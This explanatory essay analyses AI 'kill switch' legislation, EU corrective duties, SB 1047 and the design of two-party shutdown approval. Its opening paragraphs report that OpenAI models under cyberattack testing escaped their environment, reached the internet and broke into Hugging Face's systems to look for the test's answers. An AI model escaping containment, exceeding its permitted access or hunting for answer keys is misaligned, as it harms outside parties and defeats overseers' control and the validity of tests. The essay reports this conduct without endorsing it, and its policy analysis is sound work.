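The OpenAI incident became the main public argument for the bill, but it did not prompt the first draft. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft is dated 13 July. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July.

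OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of the usual restrictions reduced. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but that a research model used only inside OpenAI played the main role.

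The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concluded that the OpenAI incident would fall outside the law. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* said only that it might not qualify. That reading seems better, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model inside another company's servers has left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still under way. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the company said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation".

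Even if DHS overcame this exclusion, the incident might fail two of the bill's other tests. The research model had no outside customers, and GPT-5.6 Sol was too new to have earned $500 million in 2025.

Excluding tests makes sense because developers need to provoke bad behaviour before release, and they would look for it less thoroughly if every discovery could bring a shutdown order. This reason does not cover harm to outsiders, so Congress could end the exclusion once a model enters a system whose owner has not agreed to take part in the test. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill on advanced AI, may already go further. *Congress moves at tech pace*, whose author is not a lawyer, interprets the bill's "loss of control" category as covering any model that escapes from its test environment.

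A shutdown power would have helped in July only after somebody noticed the intrusion, which Hugging Face detected and stopped on its own systems. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has argued that lawmakers should require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes him as saying that AI systems are not yet at the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut ...". The July incident weakens his claim that AI systems cannot yet grab computers, but there is no sign that OpenAI was unable to stop its models. Gates has a good case for monitoring, though it would protect nobody if the company could not act on what it found.

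### The bill's progress and foreign customers

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it. Lieu's influence is growing because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and their party will control both chambers in the new Congress. But President Trump said before the midterm elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

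On 16 September, US Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by a procedure that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy's bill would let the company decide whether to use the switch. A foreign customer might prefer this, because it would not give Washington another way to order a cut-off. But it would give potential victims of a dangerous model less protection, because a company may delay a shutdown that would lose it money.

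Lieu and Moran's bill contains no special protection for foreign customers. An order would depend on what a model did, not who was using it, so a French hospital and a Texan one would usually lose access together. That improves on the Commerce Department's June letter, which shut out foreigners by law. But the bill would also let DHS order particular accounts suspended after an incident, and some of those might belong to foreign institutions.

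When writing its rules, DHS would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Homeland Security Act, which the bill would amend, uses that term for systems vital to the United States, so DHS could ignore the effect on a hospital in Lyon. The hospital should receive notice, but it could not appeal and would have to rely on the vendor to do so.

### Europe's corrective duties and California's veto

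The EU leaves the first decision about disabling a high-risk AI system to the company that provides it. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". High-risk systems include many that companies and public bodies use in recruitment, education or migration, and some AI inside regulated products. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or basic rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

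Article 20 can apply before an accident happens, so it suits a danger discovered early better than the American bill does. Its trigger is also very broad, since a system can break the Act through poor documentation as well as a dangerous fault. The required response therefore depends largely on the words "as appropriate". A provider could correct a missing record while the system kept running, but might have to disable a system that gives wrong medical advice. The article does not require a remote switch, and the supplier of a static deployment could try to meet its duty by telling customers to stop using the product.

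The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the change took effect. A patient whose hospital uses a high-risk AI system will therefore wait at least another year for the protection these duties provide, although other safety laws may already apply.

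Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission a separate power over large general-purpose models such as Claude. The Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and the Act allows fines for refusing. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer to reduce the danger another way. Anthropic would have welcomed such talks in June, but the article does not require the Commission to hold them and gives customers no part in them.

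SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to build the ability to shut it down. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every running copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The duty would have covered unreleased models above these thresholds, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act concentrates on models that a company already offers to customers.

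SB 1047's wording about control mattered to publishers of open weights, who had feared that the bill would make them responsible for stopping copies they could not reach. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines their customers were using, which would have provided a second way to stop a model if its developer refused to act. Developers would have had to consider the damage a shutdown might do to critical infrastructure, but would not have had to build any milder option.

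Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He argued that a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Much of this also applies to the AI Kill Switch Act. A $100 million threshold covers models that could have unusual abilities, but it is a poor guide to how much an error or outage would harm a hospital.

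### Chavez's limits on cutting off allies

Chavez focuses on the foreign customers the American bill leaves unprotected. He proposes that the US government limit its power over allies and trusted partners, as long as they keep security commitments in return. The limits would cover systems whose failure would affect the public, such as those in health care, but not every account an ally holds.

Under his proposal, the United States could cut off an ally only for listed reasons: evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, using it for forbidden military or spying purposes, stealing a model's weights, suffering a grave security failure, or "similar damaging actions". The ally would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, with a faster procedure for real emergencies. The government would also have to name the law it was using, so that nobody could present the cut-off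 as the vendor's own decision. Such a statement would have prevented much of the confusion over who disconnected the prosecutor Karim Khan.

A full cut-off would come only after milder steps, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover to another supplier. Even then, AI that an ally relies on for essential public services would keep running. If the concern was about a model rather than a particular customer, the government would have to choose the narrowest restriction that addressed that concern. The June letter would have failed this test, because two weeks later Commerce found a way to let approved organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5.

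In Chavez's proposal, "similar damaging actions" could cover almost anything the US government disliked, and the rules for cut-offs do not name a court or panel to decide whether an action qualifies. His promise of continuity also needs an exception for safety recalls, so that it protects the public service rather than a particular model. If a hospital's model starts recommending fatal doses, the hospital needs to keep treating patients, but with an older version or its own staff.

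Chavez would first try these limits in deals under the American AI Exports Program, which gives government support to sales of American AI abroad, and later put them into law. Until then a president could revoke them, and he describes the present imbalance as "permanent power, temporary restraint". Breaking a public promise would still have consequences, because other buyers would notice if American officials went back on a commitment such as their "ironclad" promise to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates. But an American promise would not have helped Nayara, the Indian refinery that lost its email because of EU sanctions, so customers would need similar commitments from every government with authority over their vendor.

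### Microsoft's promises to Europe

Besides keeping a copy of code in Switzerland, Microsoft has promised European oversight of its European operations and says it will challenge orders to suspend them. These commitments have some value, because a vendor that has publicly promised to go to court will find it harder to comply quietly, and a lawsuit may force the government to explain the order.

None of this overrides a binding order, and Microsoft would usually have to comply while the case continued, unless a court suspended the order. A ruling in Microsoft's favour six months later would do little for a ministry that had lost its email on the first day. The promise refers to suspensions of Microsoft's European operations, so it may not help an individual customer under sanctions.

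The Swiss code is a form of escrow, in which somebody keeps a copy of a product for customers to use if the supplier stops serving them. To run the service, European partners would also need data centres, trained staff, customers' data and a supply of security fixes. They could face legal trouble, because American export controls can still apply to American technology after it leaves the country. A partner without business in the United States might take that risk, but a large European cloud company that buys American chips would probably hesitate.

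### Updates, escrow and fallbacks

A contract can require customer-approved updates, in which the vendor supplies a new version of the model for testing and changes the live system only after the customer accepts it. A hospital, for example, could run both versions on 500 old patient records and have doctors compare the summaries. However, the vendor has to keep the old version available in the meantime, and a customer who can refuse every update can leave a dangerous version running.

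A deadline would solve most of this problem. Ordinary updates could wait for the hospital's approval. For an urgent safety fix, the hospital might have to install the new version, stop using the faulty function or move to its fallback within 24 hours, but it could choose which. If the fault could kill patients within hours, the vendor should stop the function first and let the hospital choose afterwards.

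Escrow for an AI model has to include the weights, the software that runs them, and enough instructions for somebody else to operate the system. The contract should say which events release this material to the customer, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or a cut-off that lasts more than ten days. It should also require a trial run, since a customer who first opens the material in an emergency may find that it does not work on the available machines.

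Releasing the weights of a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of recall. An escrow agent could avoid this by running the model for the customer and never handing over the weights. The agent would then control shutdown and could still act on a safety warning. It should be in a country that the vendor's government cannot force to act, and the contract should not allow release when the vendor has withdrawn a model as unsafe.

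A fallback is less ambitious but more useful for most customers. A vendor or regulator should ask for evidence that it works. The hospital could turn its model off for one day every three months and count how many records its staff complete without it. The test would also show how long staff could keep working that way. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, so a fallback that depends on staff working overtime for a weekend would not have been enough.

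### How many people should approve a shutdown

Requiring two parties to approve a shutdown makes mistakes and abuse harder, but it also makes necessary shutdowns less likely. Suppose each party wrongly agrees to 10% of unjustified shutdowns and wrongly refuses 10% of justified ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly agree only

10% × 10% = 1% of the time.

Suppose two parties each judge correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other. If both must approve a shutdown, 81% of justified shutdowns go ahead (90% × 90%) and 19% fail, while 1% of unjustified ones go ahead. If either party can act alone, only 1% of justified shutdowns fail, but 19% of unjustified ones go ahead.

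One way to avoid this trade-off is to let one party approve a suspension of up to three days and require both to approve anything longer. The table compares three rules for 100 unjustified requests and 100 justified ones, assuming that a long shutdown lasts 30 days and that the first party does not change its mind.

| Rule | Days of service wrongly lost | Dangerous models never stopped | Dangerous models stopped for only three days |
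|---|---|---|---|
| One approver for all 30 days | 300 | 10 | 0 |
| Two approvers from the start | 30 | 19 | 0 |
| One approver for three days, two for the rest | 57 | 10 | 9 |

Under the last rule, ten unjustified requests each cause a three-day suspension, and one of those suspensions continues for another 27 days. Customers lose far less service than with a single approver, and the number of dangerous models that escape the first suspension does not rise. But nine dangerous models come back after three days. That number should be lower in practice, because both parties will have had time to examine better evidence. The vendor could also keep its own hosted model off.

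These benefits shrink if the two parties rely on the same information. Suppose a misleading report fools both of them in 5% of unjustified cases, and separate mistakes bring each party's total error rate to 10%. They would then wrongly agree in about 5.3% of unjustified cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. A second approver who only reads the first one's memorandum adds little protection, so each should have its own experts and access to the original data.

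The rule also has to cover what happens when someone does not respond. In the staged version, the suspension ends unless both parties extend it, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act an order continues if DHS ignores the company's request. Ending a suspension by default protects customers from delays by officials, but the second approver must then have staff available at weekends.

A requirement for two approvals is easier to enforce when the customer runs the model on its own machines than when the vendor hosts it. Software on the customer's machines could refuse a shutdown command unless it carried two digital signatures, one of them from an institution in the customer's country. A vendor that hosts the model can always turn off its own computers. A contract could forbid this, but an order from the vendor's government would override the contract.

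### A hospital, a tractor and a classified network

The same five questions lead to different rules for different products, because the product determines who would suffer from a shutdown and who would suffer from a fault.

| | Hospital with a foreign hosted model | Leased tractor | Model on a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the ability? | The vendor; the hospital can also stop its own use | The manufacturer for faults, the leasing company for debts | The military |
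| What allows its use? | A dangerous fault or serious misuse | A dangerous fault, theft or an undisputed debt | A fault that either the vendor or the military finds |
| Who decides? | The vendor for three days, then a health regulator too | The manufacturer for faults, a court or arbitrator for debts | One officer briefly, then two independent offices |
| How narrow must it be? | One function or an older version first | Never while the machine is moving | Harmless work continues where possible |
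| Who can appeal? | The hospital | The farmer | The commander |

The hospital's national health regulator would be a good second approver for a long suspension, because it is responsible for patients who might be harmed by a faulty model or by losing access to the model. Its approval should be required only for suspending the hospital's own service. If the regulator could also block action against other accounts, a government could use that power to protect someone using the model for cyberattacks.

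These rules would not stop a foreign government from ordering a cut-off. The contract could still require the vendor to tell the hospital immediately, name the law involved, apply for a licence to continue, and let the hospital download its records if the law allows.

The reason for shutting down a leased tractor matters more than who owns it. If the manufacturer finds that the automatic steering is dangerous, it should be able to disable that function at once and leave the farmer able to drive by hand. A missed payment is not an emergency, so the leasing company should give notice and, if the farmer disputes the debt, wait for a court or arbitrator. Even the 15 days' notice in UCITA, the American model law on software, could run out in the middle of the harvest. The lease could therefore rule out a shutdown for debt during the harvest, perhaps in return for a deposit. If somebody steals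 the tractor, neither the farmer nor the leasing company has a reason to object to a lock, so they can request one together.

On a classified network, the AI Kill Switch Act could conflict with the Pentagon's insistence that vendors have no operational veto. The bill would require a company that meets its thresholds to be able to shut down its technology, and it makes no exception for military copies. Read literally, the bill could force Anthropic to build the kill switch that the Pentagon once accused it of having. DHS could avoid the conflict by limiting the duty to copies that the vendor controls, as SB 1047 did. An equivalent rule would then need to require the Pentagon to be able to stop its own copies.

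An officer who sees a model make a dangerous error should be able to suspend it for a few hours without asking anyone. A longer withdrawal could need approval from the military's testing office and a second body, which should not be the command using the model. If the testing office refused 10% of justified withdrawals and a commander in the middle of a campaign independently refused half, 55% would be blocked (1 − 0.9 × 0.5). The second body could instead be a testing team from another branch of the armed forces, which would have less reason to refuse. The commander could appeal a withdrawal to a higher headquarters.
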